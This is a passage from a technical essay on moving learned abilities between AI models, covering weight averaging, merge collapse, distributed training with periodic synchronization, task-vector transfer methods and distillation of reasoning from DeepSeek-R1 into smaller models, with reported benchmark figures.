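Each τ is a task vector, each α sets how much of it to use, and λ scales the total. Setting an α to −1 subtracts its task vector, which can weaken an unwanted ability.

Equally accurate models can gain different amounts from averaging. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with different amounts of randomness in their updates. Larger learning rates and smaller batches of examples both add randomness. Averaging two models typically raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2, but by only 0.2 points at a learning rate of 0.01, although the single models were about equally accurate.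 The advantage disappeared when there was too much randomness. They found a similar benefit from larger learning rates in a small language model.

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead used models that were already available online. For each of four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, they found 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of them with six methods, and scored the results on 16 standard tests.

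Only plain task arithmetic helped reliably. Merging two models this way left the average score about the same as the base model's. With six or more, every merge beat the base model, and with all 12 the average gain was 1.0 percentage points. Several newer methods, designed to reduce conflicts between task vectors, did worse. One of them, Iso-C, scored 5.4 points below the base model when merging 12 models. Hitit and colleagues connect such losses with how far a method moves the weights from the base model, because the methods that did worst moved them much further.

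They also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned model in three of the four cases, but in those three the best fine-tuned model was barely better than the base model or worse. It scored below the base on these tests for both Qwen models and only 0.1 points above it for the smaller Llama model. The larger Llama model is the only case in which a fine-tuned version beat the base by a substantial margin, 59.0 to 56.9, and no merge matched that version. Merging all 12 gave a gain of about 1.6 points over the base, three quarters of the best version's gain.

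Most of the individual versions had lost general ability in fine-tuning, and only a quarter beat their base model. Averaging may help partly because fine-tuning damaged the models in different ways, so the damage cancels out while some shared improvement remains. A developer can get a slightly better general model this way at almost no cost, but averaging is a poor way to preserve a large gain in one skill.

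### When merging makes models collapse

Sometimes merging two models destroys a skill that both original models have. Alibaba trained two specialists from its 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model, one for mathematics and one for code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist solves 84.4 per cent and the code specialist 81.8. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) scaled the two task vectors to the same length, averaged them and added half of the average to the base model. The merged model solved 22.0 per cent of the problems. Its average score over six tests was 49.5, against 68.0 for the base model. When they added the full average of the task vectors, that score fell to 28.8.

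This was one of 22 merges in the study. Seven were destructive, usually scoring more than 10 points below the base model. The other 15 scored within a point of the base model or beat it.

To predict the outcome, Lee and colleagues calculate how much the specialists disagree about each weight:

interference = average of (each change)² − (average change)²

This is the variance of the changes. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.03 and the other lowers it by 0.01, the average change is 0.01 and the interference is 0.0005 − 0.0001 = 0.0004. Its square root, 0.02, is twice the average change, so there is more disagreement than agreement about this weight. The warning score for a merge of K specialists is

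score = c × √(average interference / K)

where c is the share of the average that the merge adds to the base. A high score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues had predicted 14 of the outcomes beforehand, and 12 of those predictions were right.

One of the misses was a merge of Alibaba's code specialist with a later version of the same specialist that had learned to follow instructions. The two hardly disagree, so the score was low, but the merged model averaged 39.3, nearly 29 points below the base. This is likely because both had moved a long way from the base in the same direction, and the merge went only about halfway. If so, a barrier can exist even between a model and its own descendant once the descendant has trained long enough.

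Another of their experiments shows the effect of longer training. They continued pre-training two copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the two did no harm. They then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy improved in its own field, with perplexity on Japanese falling from 16.7 to 12.2, but the merged model scored 20 points lower than the base model. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) likewise found that overtrained specialist models spoil a simple average, which counts every weight of every specialist equally, including weights that have picked up quirks of the training data.

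Lee and colleagues propose a repair that averages the task vectors and then discards whatever doesn't stand out from the disagreement between them. For the mathematics and code merge, this brings the six-test average back to 67.8. The repaired change affects only 0.1 per cent of the weights it could alter and is about a fiftieth as large as the plain average. Shrinking the whole average to that size, without choosing any weights, gave 68.1, so on this measure the repair works mainly by merging very little. The repaired model did slightly better than the base on coding, scoring 65.9 compared with 62.8 on one version of the HumanEval test. But on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, it solved 30.2 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the mathematics specialist, so much of the specialist's skill had not carried over.

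In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of several base models on each of eight language tasks, then merged the eight specialists from each base model. They measured losses relative to each specialist's score, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25 per cent. On average, the merged models lost between 13 and 34 per cent with four of the merging methods, and up to 66 per cent with a fifth, DARE, which deletes random parts of the task vectors and scales up the rest. They also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists from a public collection. In two thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent.

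The losses varied widely between tasks, which the average scores don't show. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and a plain average, the score for judging whether film reviews are positive fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent. The score for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.0 to 63.2, about what a model would get by always answering "no". The largest drop, from 78.9 to 19.7, was on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. WNLI questions have two possible answers and the usual test set contains only 71 of them, so a score this far below guessing suggests an oddity of the test as well as lost knowledge.

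Cao and colleagues conclude that some combinations of tasks merge badly whichever method is used. The choice of task had a strong statistical effect on the loss, but they detected no effect from the choice of method. They also gave the specialists the same inputs and compared the numbers each produced in its last layer. Specialists whose numbers were far apart tended to merge badly. When they replaced the most incompatible task in one group with a better match, the group's worst loss fell from 71 per cent to 18.

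They also offer a mathematical explanation. If two specialists represent the same input by points a distance Δ apart, no single model can be closer than Δ/2 to both, so the squared error for one of them is at least Δ²/4. This bound is correct, but their theorem assumes that every blend of the specialists has a low training loss, which is false when a merge collapses. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a blend would stop working, though the distance between representations may still be a useful warning sign.

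The two studies seem to disagree about how much the weights can predict, but they used different measures and baselines. Cao and colleagues found that conflicts between task vectors predicted little, while Lee and colleagues predicted most of their collapses from the weights alone. The measures that failed for Cao and colleagues are all ratios or angles, which don't reflect the size of the changes. Lee and colleagues also found measures of opposing signs useless, and predicted collapses from the absolute size of the disagreement instead. They compare merged models with the base, while Cao and colleagues compare them with the specialists, so a merge that returns the base model counts as harmless for Lee and colleagues but as a failure for Cao and colleagues.

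This also explains why a shared start helps less as the number of tasks grows. If a developer averages eight task vectors, each specialist's change enters at one eighth of its strength, and a skill that only one specialist has may fade. If the developer scales the average up to compensate, the disagreements between specialists grow too. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured merges of up to six tasks at three strengths and found that the damage increased with both the number of tasks and the strength. Lee and colleagues merged eight specialists without harm, but their method added only an eighth of the average, or one sixty-fourth of each specialist's change. The merged model scored 68.0, and the base model scored 68.1.

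### Copies that train apart and synchronize

Specialist models are merged once, at the end of training, whereas DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) combines copies of a model repeatedly during training. Each copy trains alone for a number of steps, then the copies pool their changes and start again from the shared result. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023 for training one large model on several groups of machines with slow connections between them. Synchronizing every 500 steps instead of every step, for example, cuts the number of communications by a factor of 500.

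According to Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo's final performance is comparable to that of ordinary training, in which the copies pool their gradients at every step. The copies start each round with identical weights and train toward the same goal, usually predicting the next token, on different parts of the same dataset. Their weights have little time to diverge, and if an average is slightly worse than it should be, the next round of training can correct it, whereas no further training follows a merge of finished specialists.

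Recent work tries to make this practical for very large runs. Some variants of DiLoCo send updates while the machines keep computing, and others replace AdamW with Muon for the training within each copy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* aims to make training withstand disruptions, and *DistP* (2026) addresses how to reuse training settings across runs without a new search for each. These methods all still produce a single model, whose copies share an architecture and regularly return to shared weights.

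DiLoCo is a good test of Hinton's claim that identical copies of a network can train on different data and pool what they learn. The claim is exactly right when the copies are averaged at every step. DiLoCo shows that it is still roughly right when the copies train separately for a while before being averaged, as long as they have the same objective and similar data.

Hinton's account becomes much weaker if the copies specialize before they share what they have learned. The Japanese and biomedical models were two copies of one network that studied different datasets, just as Hinton describes, but after up to 2 billion tokens each, averaging their changes ruined the result. His account therefore depends on how often the copies synchronize and how much they change in between. They probably need to synchronize more often when their datasets are less alike.

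Averaging also dilutes what a single copy has learned. Suppose one copy among a thousand reads about a new theorem and changes a weight by 0.01 to store it, while the others leave that weight alone. The average change is 0.00001, which may be far too small for any copy to know the theorem afterwards. Ordinary training dilutes a rare example in a large batch in the same way, but the network can still learn the fact if the example is repeated or the fact appears elsewhere. A thousand copies that pool their changes can read a thousand times as much text in the same time, which supports Hinton's view that digital systems can learn far more than one person, although each copy doesn't instantly learn everything the others have read.

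## Experiments that move an update from one model into another

Averaging two models blends everything in them. A developer who wants only last year's fine-tuning gain in this year's model can move the task vector instead, with one subtraction and one addition:

new model = new base model + α × (old fine-tuned model − old base model)

The number α scales the update and is often 1. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 in the old model, and the new base model has 0.20 in that position, the new model gets 0.23. The extra 0.03 is useful only if the weight has the same function in both models. This is mostly true when task arithmetic is applied to descendants of one model. With two base models, the outcome depends largely on how much they differ.

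### Two versions of Llama

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Meta released each version as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers added each version's task vector to the other version's base model, with no further training.

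| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + update from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + update from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

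MATH is a set of competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

In mathematics, the receiving model ends up about as good as the model that supplied the update. With the older update, Llama 3.1 solves 29.9 per cent of MATH, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct. With the newer update, Llama 3.0 rises from 17.3 to 44.7 per cent, well above Llama 3.0 Instruct. About nine tenths of the original gain carries over on both mathematics tests, in both directions. For the newer update, the share is lower on other tests, at about half on MMLU and about two fifths on GPQA.

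Gains from reinforcement learning can also transfer. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3.1 from the Llama 3.1 base model in several stages, ending with reinforcement learning. Adding the full update from all these stages to Llama 3.0 raises its GSM8K score from 55.6 to 85.8 and its MATH score from 17.3 to 39.5, compared with 89.9 and 43.3 for Tülu 3.1 itself. Most of this improvement probably comes from the earlier stages. With the previous version, Tülu 3, the update from before reinforcement learning brings Llama 3.0 to 81.1 on GSM8K. Including reinforcement learning adds 4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH.

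Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, and moved the updates to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2 and the Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

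Plain addition would hardly work this well between models from separate random starts, so the two Llamas probably share a long stretch of training.

### Where transfer stops working

To find the limits, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights whose developer published checkpoints (the weights saved at intermediate points of pre-training). They took three checkpoints from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from a short second stage with more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and applied each resulting update to the other four.

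Transferring an update between the two late checkpoints works about as well as fine-tuning directly. The last checkpoint solves 65.5 per cent of GSM8K without fine-tuning, 75.5 per cent after its own fine-tuning, and 77.1 per cent with the update from the other late checkpoint. But the update from the earliest checkpoint cuts its score to 19.6 per cent. All five checkpoints come from one training run, so a common origin isn't enough for transfer to work.

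Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are close and linearly mode connected, and that stronger models benefit more from an update. Closeness can't fully explain the results, because the distance between two sets of weights is the same in both directions, yet transfer can help in one direction and hurt in the other. Adding the update from the final first-stage checkpoint to the next checkpoint raises its score from 64.5 to 68.6, while the reverse transfer lowers the earlier checkpoint's score from 24.4 to 22.6. Perhaps the later checkpoint had already learned much of the mathematics during the second stage, so its fine-tuning update leaves out things the earlier checkpoint still has to learn.

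An update that lowers a model's score can still help later training. The earliest update cut the last checkpoint's score to 19.6, but ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6, about 3 points higher than fine-tuning reached without the update. Some of this advantage may come from extra training, since the update already contains a full round of training on the same examples.

They also carried an update forward through all five checkpoints, fine-tuning again at each. At the third checkpoint, this method scored 67.0, against 60.4 for fine-tuning from scratch. At the fifth, the scores were 77.5 and about 75.5. The inherited gain persisted but didn't grow from one version to the next.

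### Same architecture, different pre-training

For more distant pairs of models, researchers mostly use CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. A CLIP model can attempt any classification task before fine-tuning, which gives a baseline. Several groups have pre-trained the same CLIP architecture on different collections of web images. The resulting models have weights of the same shape, but a weight in one model need not play the same role as the weight in the same position in another.

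A group centered on the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia has published three methods for such pairs. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first, TransFusion, which matches the two base models before moving the update. It starts by pairing whole attention heads, because reordering all of a layer's units at once can mix units from different heads and change what the model computes. It pairs the heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units, and then reorders the units within each pair. It applies the same reordering to the task vector and adds the result to the target. TransFusion needs only the two base models' weights, without any data, and can reuse one match for every later task vector.

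The gains are small. On photographs of house numbers, adding the raw update lowered the target's score by 22.0 percentage points, while adding the reordered update raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, the raw update lowered the score by 7.6 points and the reordered one raised it by 5.0. On road signs, the raw update lowered it by 5.4 and the reordered one raised it by 1.1. The source specialists scored above 95 per cent on these tasks and the unmodified target between 43 and 49, so even the best transfer achieved only about a tenth of the likely gain from fine-tuning.

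The second method, GradFix, leaves the task vector in its original order and deletes the parts that look harmful. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) calculate the target's gradient on a few labeled examples, which vote on the sign for each weight. The rule for each entry is

keep the entry if its sign is opposite to the gradient's sign; otherwise set it to 0

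GradFix needs labeled examples and the target model's gradients on them, but it doesn't train the target. The two models must have weights of the same shape. Every remaining term in the dot product of the gradient and the filtered update is negative, so a small enough step along that update must lower the loss on the labeled examples.

In the two-neuron example, the task vector from network A was (1, −1), and B's gradient has the same two signs. GradFix would therefore delete the entire update and leave B unchanged, even though swapping the update's two entries would have transferred the whole gain.

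With one labeled example per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five image tasks from 54.5 to 64.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the target model on the full data gave 94.7 per cent. Training the target briefly on the same few examples gave about 59.9 per cent, however, so the old model's update contributed a little under half of the 10-point gain.

Rinaldi and colleagues also tried an ideal filter, which deletes the entries of the old update whose signs disagree with the target's own full fine-tuning update. This scored 85.7, or 92.9 when they flipped those entries instead of deleting them. They take these scores as a sign of how much the method could improve. But the filter uses the sign of each weight's change from the training that transfer is supposed to replace, so the high scores are weak evidence about what the old update contains.

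GradFix did better with language. The source was T5, a Google language model, and the target was FLAN-T5, a variant with extra training on instructions. Most of the tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 50 labeled examples per class, the target's average rose from 43.5 to 58.5 per cent, compared with 89.4 after full fine-tuning. Training on the same examples alone left the target at 42.3, so the improvement depended on the old update.

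### Models of different widths

When one model's layers are wider than the other's, the task vector no longer fits. A developer can pad it with zeros, but that still assumes that numbers in the same position play the same role in both models. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Theseus that uses the models' behavior to work out how their numbers correspond.

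First, both base models process the same inputs, and Theseus records their activations, the numbers that enter and leave each layer. For a given layer, each row of the table H_A holds model A's activations for one piece of an input, with one number per column. H_B is the corresponding table for model B.

Second, Theseus finds the rotation T that brings A's activations as close as possible to B's. This is an old problem with an exact solution, called orthogonal Procrustes:

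C = H_Aᵀ H_B = U Σ Vᵀ, so T = U Vᵀ

C records how strongly each number in A varies with each number in B. The middle step splits C into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and leaving out the stretch Σ gives the best pure rotation. If B is wider than A, T places A's space inside B's larger one. Theseus does this twice per layer, once for the layer's inputs and once for its outputs.

Third, it rotates A's task vector τ on both sides and adds the result to B:

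update for B = T_outᵀ τ T_in

Suppose a layer in A has two numbers (p, q), and the corresponding layer in the wider model B has (q, 0, p) for the same inputs. If fine-tuning made A add 0.1 times its first input to its second output, the rotated update makes B add 0.1 times its third input to its first output. Padding would have used B's first input and second output, which represent different things. In real models a rotation usually mixes many numbers, but it works the same way.

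Restricting the fit to rotations keeps the size of the update fixed. An unrestricted fit using one batch of 32 images magnified directions on which there was little data, which lowered the target model's accuracy by 16.4 points.

In the main test, Theseus moved updates for eight image tasks from one CLIP model to a wider one with different pre-training data. The wider model averaged 58.76 per cent before any update and 90.39 per cent after being fine-tuned directly. Theseus raised the average by 5.83 points with one batch of data, 7.84 with two (about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning) and 10.72 with 50 (about a third). Padding the update with zeros instead lowered the average by 0.26 points, and a random update raised it by 0.24.

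The gains varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 57.1 to 77.2 per cent, while accuracy on car models rose only from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent. Fine-tuning could not have added much to accuracy on car models either.

Theseus also worked between models of different depths. Rinaldi and colleagues stretched a 12-block model to 24 blocks by inserting averages of neighboring blocks, after which the fine-tuned version of this source model scored only 17.9 per cent. Its update still raised the deeper target from 73.6 to 80.2 per cent, so the layers of a model that is useless as a whole can apparently still contain usable changes. Fine-tuning the target itself reached 94.6 per cent.

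The language experiments moved updates from T5-3B, which has 3 billion weights, to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on the target's internal representations without training the target itself. With 20 batches of examples, the transferred update raised accuracy on five sentence-comparison tasks from 57.9 to 79.9 per cent. With 100 batches, it raised accuracy only from 81.9 to 85.8 per cent, so the update helped more when labeled data were scarce. In a harder version that reused the old model's classifier, the score rose from 42.4 to 58.8, compared with 91.1 for full fine-tuning.

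The only writing task was summarizing news. Theseus raised the score for overlap with human summaries by 36.5 per cent, from 0.105 to 0.144, but that is still only about half the 0.282 that fine-tuning reaches.

### Matching gradients as well as activations

In May 2026, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, improved on this with a method called BiCo. It starts from how a task vector forms. For one layer and one example, a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

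−(learning rate) × gᵀ x

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it. A task vector is approximately a sum of such products. BiCo therefore rotates the input side by comparing the models' activations, as Theseus does, but rotates the output side by comparing their gradients. That requires labeled examples and one backward pass through each base model.

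On nearly the same pair of CLIP models, 100 labeled images raised the target's score from 57.7 to 76.5 per cent. Fine-tuning could reach 92.9 per cent, so this was more than half the available gain. Between two CLIP models with the same architecture, 20 examples per class recovered about two thirds of the gain. The advantage was smaller on T5, where the classifier test with 200 examples gave 71.1 per cent for the untouched target, 74.8 for Theseus and 76.1 for BiCo.

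Theseus gained only 3.8 points with 100 images in Son and colleagues' test, much less than the 7.8 points its developers reported with 64. One likely reason is that the developers chose the strength α separately for each task using labeled validation data, while Son and colleagues did no such search. The choice of α matters even for raw addition. Between the two CLIP models with the same architecture, raw addition lost 8.0 points in Son and colleagues' test but gained 0.3 when the Theseus team picked the best strength, presumably a very low one.

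Son and colleagues also included a comparison that most of this research lacks. They gave the target a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on the same labeled examples. With one example per class, this scored 64.1 per cent, compared with 59.9 for Theseus and 71.1 for BiCo. Anyone who has labels may therefore be better off taking one training step than using Theseus, although Theseus's rotations also work without labels. BiCo beat the single step, but that is a weak baseline, and a developer with five labeled examples per class would normally train for longer.

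A more recent paper, *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026), measures how fine-tuning changed the source's activations and constructs a new update that produces a similar change in the target, instead of moving the task vector. This is closer to copying behavior than to copying weights, though it still doesn't train the target.

### Has a broad gain in reasoning moved between unrelated models?

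No published work appears to show a task vector carrying a broad gain in reasoning from one large language model to an unrelated one. The published successes involve either a broad skill or dissimilar models, but not both.

The Llama experiments come closest to showing a broad improvement, since the updates improved mathematics, science and instruction-following in a model with 8 billion weights, but the models were closely related. So were those in *Reasoning Vectors* (2025), which subtracts the weights of a model fine-tuned on worked examples from those of one trained with reinforcement learning, to isolate what the reinforcement learning added. Adding the difference to a compatible Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights improved its results on GSM8K by 4.9 per cent and on a varied set of reasoning problems by 12.3 per cent. The models must be compatible because the method adds the weights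 directly, without matching them first. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) also uses direct addition.

Theseus and BiCo transfer updates between models that differ more, but almost all their tasks are classification. Son and colleagues tested only related model families, and they say that other architectures or ways of splitting text into tokens may need more general methods. In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine language models with different architectures, using activations to work out which neurons correspond. They aim to pass knowledge from a large model to a smaller one trained on scarce data. However, they fuse the models' weights rather than move the gain from one fine-tuning run.

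Other researchers transfer reasoning between models without changing their weights. *CoT Vectors* (2025) adds a list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to encourage step-by-step reasoning, and reports that a list from one model can help another. The list doesn't fit a model of a different width, so *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) converts it first. The list is far smaller than a task vector. It may work mainly by prompting the second model to use abilities it already has, and if so, it would help little with skills that model lacks.

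Reasoning may be harder to transfer than classification because a mathematical solution depends on a chain of decisions. A classifier makes only one decision per picture, so a rough copy of an update can still help. If each step of a 20-step solution is right 99 per cent of the time, the whole solution is right 82 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step this falls to 36 per cent. An imperfect transfer that lowers a classifier's accuracy by four points could therefore make most long solutions wrong. Nobody has tested this directly, and the success with the Llama models suggests that the loss can be small when the models are close enough.

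Fine-tuning one of these CLIP models for a new task takes about 2,000 training steps, which a developer can usually afford to repeat. A long reinforcement-learning run on a leading model costs far more, so its gains would be the most valuable to move, though they are also harder to move. For now, a developer who wants such gains in an unrelated model has to pay for more training, for example on the first model's outputs.

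## Experiments that train one model on another's outputs

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of an improved model, its teacher. This can be done even when the two models are too different to share an update, and it has transferred large gains in reasoning between unrelated language models.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest version, the student trains on the teacher's text. For example, the teacher solves 3x + 5 = 20 step by step, and the student learns to predict that solution one token at a time, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning.

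The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word or number. After "so x equals", the teacher might give "5" a probability of 0.90 and "15" a probability of 0.06, because forgetting to divide by 3 is a common mistake. The written solution contains only the "5", so training on the probabilities also teaches the student which wrong answers are more plausible. Hinton and colleagues trained models this way in 2015.

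In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores it. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss:

loss = average over questions x and student solutions y of [ sum over positions t of KL( p_S ‖ p_T ) ]

KL( p_S ‖ p_T ) = sum over tokens v of p_S(v) × log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the question and everything the student has generated so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the student gives "5" and "15" a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss at that position is 0.51.

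*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this loss works like a reward of log p_T − log p_S for each token. In the example, the student gets +0.59 for writing "5" and −1.61 for writing "15". A checking program gives only one reward for the whole solution, so the teacher's scores give much more detail about where the solution went wrong.

On-policy training also lets the student practice recovering from its own mistakes, including ones that rarely appear in the teacher's solutions. But the teacher has to run throughout the student's training, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's text. The exact loss also requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the student's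 16 most likely tokens at each position instead.

### Why outputs fit any architecture

In the two-neuron example, adding A's task vector to B left B unable to respond to its input. Now suppose A has learned 2|x|, and B trains on A's outputs instead. A outputs 2 for both x = 1 and x = −1. Training compares B's outputs with these numbers and calculates the gradient at B's own weights, so B learns just as it would if a person had supplied the correct answers.

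Reordering A's neurons doesn't affect the calculation, and neither do the other symmetries described earlier, because they leave the outputs unchanged. The student can also have more layers, wider layers or an entirely different design.

A student model can learn from text written by a teacher model with a different vocabulary, because the student can split that text into its own tokens. The teacher's full probabilities are harder to transfer between vocabularies, since each one refers to a token in the teacher's vocabulary.

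### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

The best-known test of distilled reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to improve a base model with 671 billion weights. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, the score of a first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more rounds of training and scored 79.8 per cent.

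DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 training examples, three quarters of them in mathematics or code. For the reasoning problems, it sampled several solutions to each and kept only the correct ones. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on this collection, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model it had used for one of the six, training it for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems.

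| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
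| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

GPQA Diamond is a difficult part of the GPQA science test, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

The distilled 32B model beats the one trained directly with reinforcement learning on all four tests, including by 25.6 points on AIME and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench. Its scores are fairly close to those of its teacher, which has about 20 times as many weights. The two Llama students show that the gain can carry over to another company's models, although the 70B Llama scores no higher on AIME than the 32B Qwen.

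The comparison is strong evidence that training on written solutions can transfer a gain in reasoning, but it doesn't show that distillation takes less computing overall, because the distilled model benefited from the computing that went into the larger teacher. DeepSeek also made the comparison with only one base model and didn't list that model's scores before training, so the share of the teacher's gain that carried over is unknown. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite for small Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models, with reinforcement learning ahead of distillation.

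The 32B student may have lost even less than the table suggests, because an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, not the final one, wrote the reasoning solutions it was trained on. That version had been through only the first main round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version of the work, gives its AIME score as 74.0, only 1.4 points above the student's.

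DeepSeek also fine-tuned the original 671-billion-weight base model on the same collection. The resulting model scored 78.1 on AIME, higher than the intermediate version that had written the solutions. Training on this text therefore gave the base model all of the intermediate version's measured gain on AIME, and a little more. The extra gain probably came from discarding the wrong solutions before training.

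### How general the transferred reasoning is

A student could improve only by solving more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning made the same base model more reliable but did not enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Distillation apparently gave the student some new ways of reasoning, though the finding rests on a single distilled model.

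Some of what a student learns also helps outside the subject it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small mathematics expert to train a stronger student on mathematics problems only. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, the student's score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 56.5 with a modified method. The expert scored 51.8.

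The student may have learned to work through problems at length, which would help with science questions even if it learned no science. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9 with the ordinary method and rose to 27.0 with the modified one. These changes are too small to show much, but they give no sign that improving at mathematics made the student more capable in general.

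### When the teacher is much stronger

In DeepSeek's experiment, the 1.5B and 32B Qwen students trained on the same solutions but scored 28.9 and 72.6 on AIME, respectively. The smaller model had less capacity to store what the solutions contained, and it was also weaker before this training.

A small student may even learn more from a weaker teacher than from the best one available. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the stronger teacher's solutions having more subtle steps than the student can absorb, and suggests starting with a simple teacher and moving to stronger ones later. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds that a correct solution can still be useless to a particular student, and tests for this by checking whether the student can finish the solution when given part of it. It is less clear how much the problem matters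 in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that earlier studies hadn't examined it under realistic conditions.

The gap also varies from problem to problem. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) has both models attempt each training problem eight times. If the student never succeeds and the teacher sometimes does, the student has a knowledge gap. If the student succeeds sometimes but less often than the teacher, it has a precision gap. A knowledge gap is harder to close with on-policy distillation because the teacher can only score what the student writes, and the student may never write the step it needs.

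Eight attempts are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably, because a student with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight 43 per cent of the time. Still, the distinction helps explain why a student's average score can rise a lot while it continues to fail the hardest problems.

### Students that surpass their teachers

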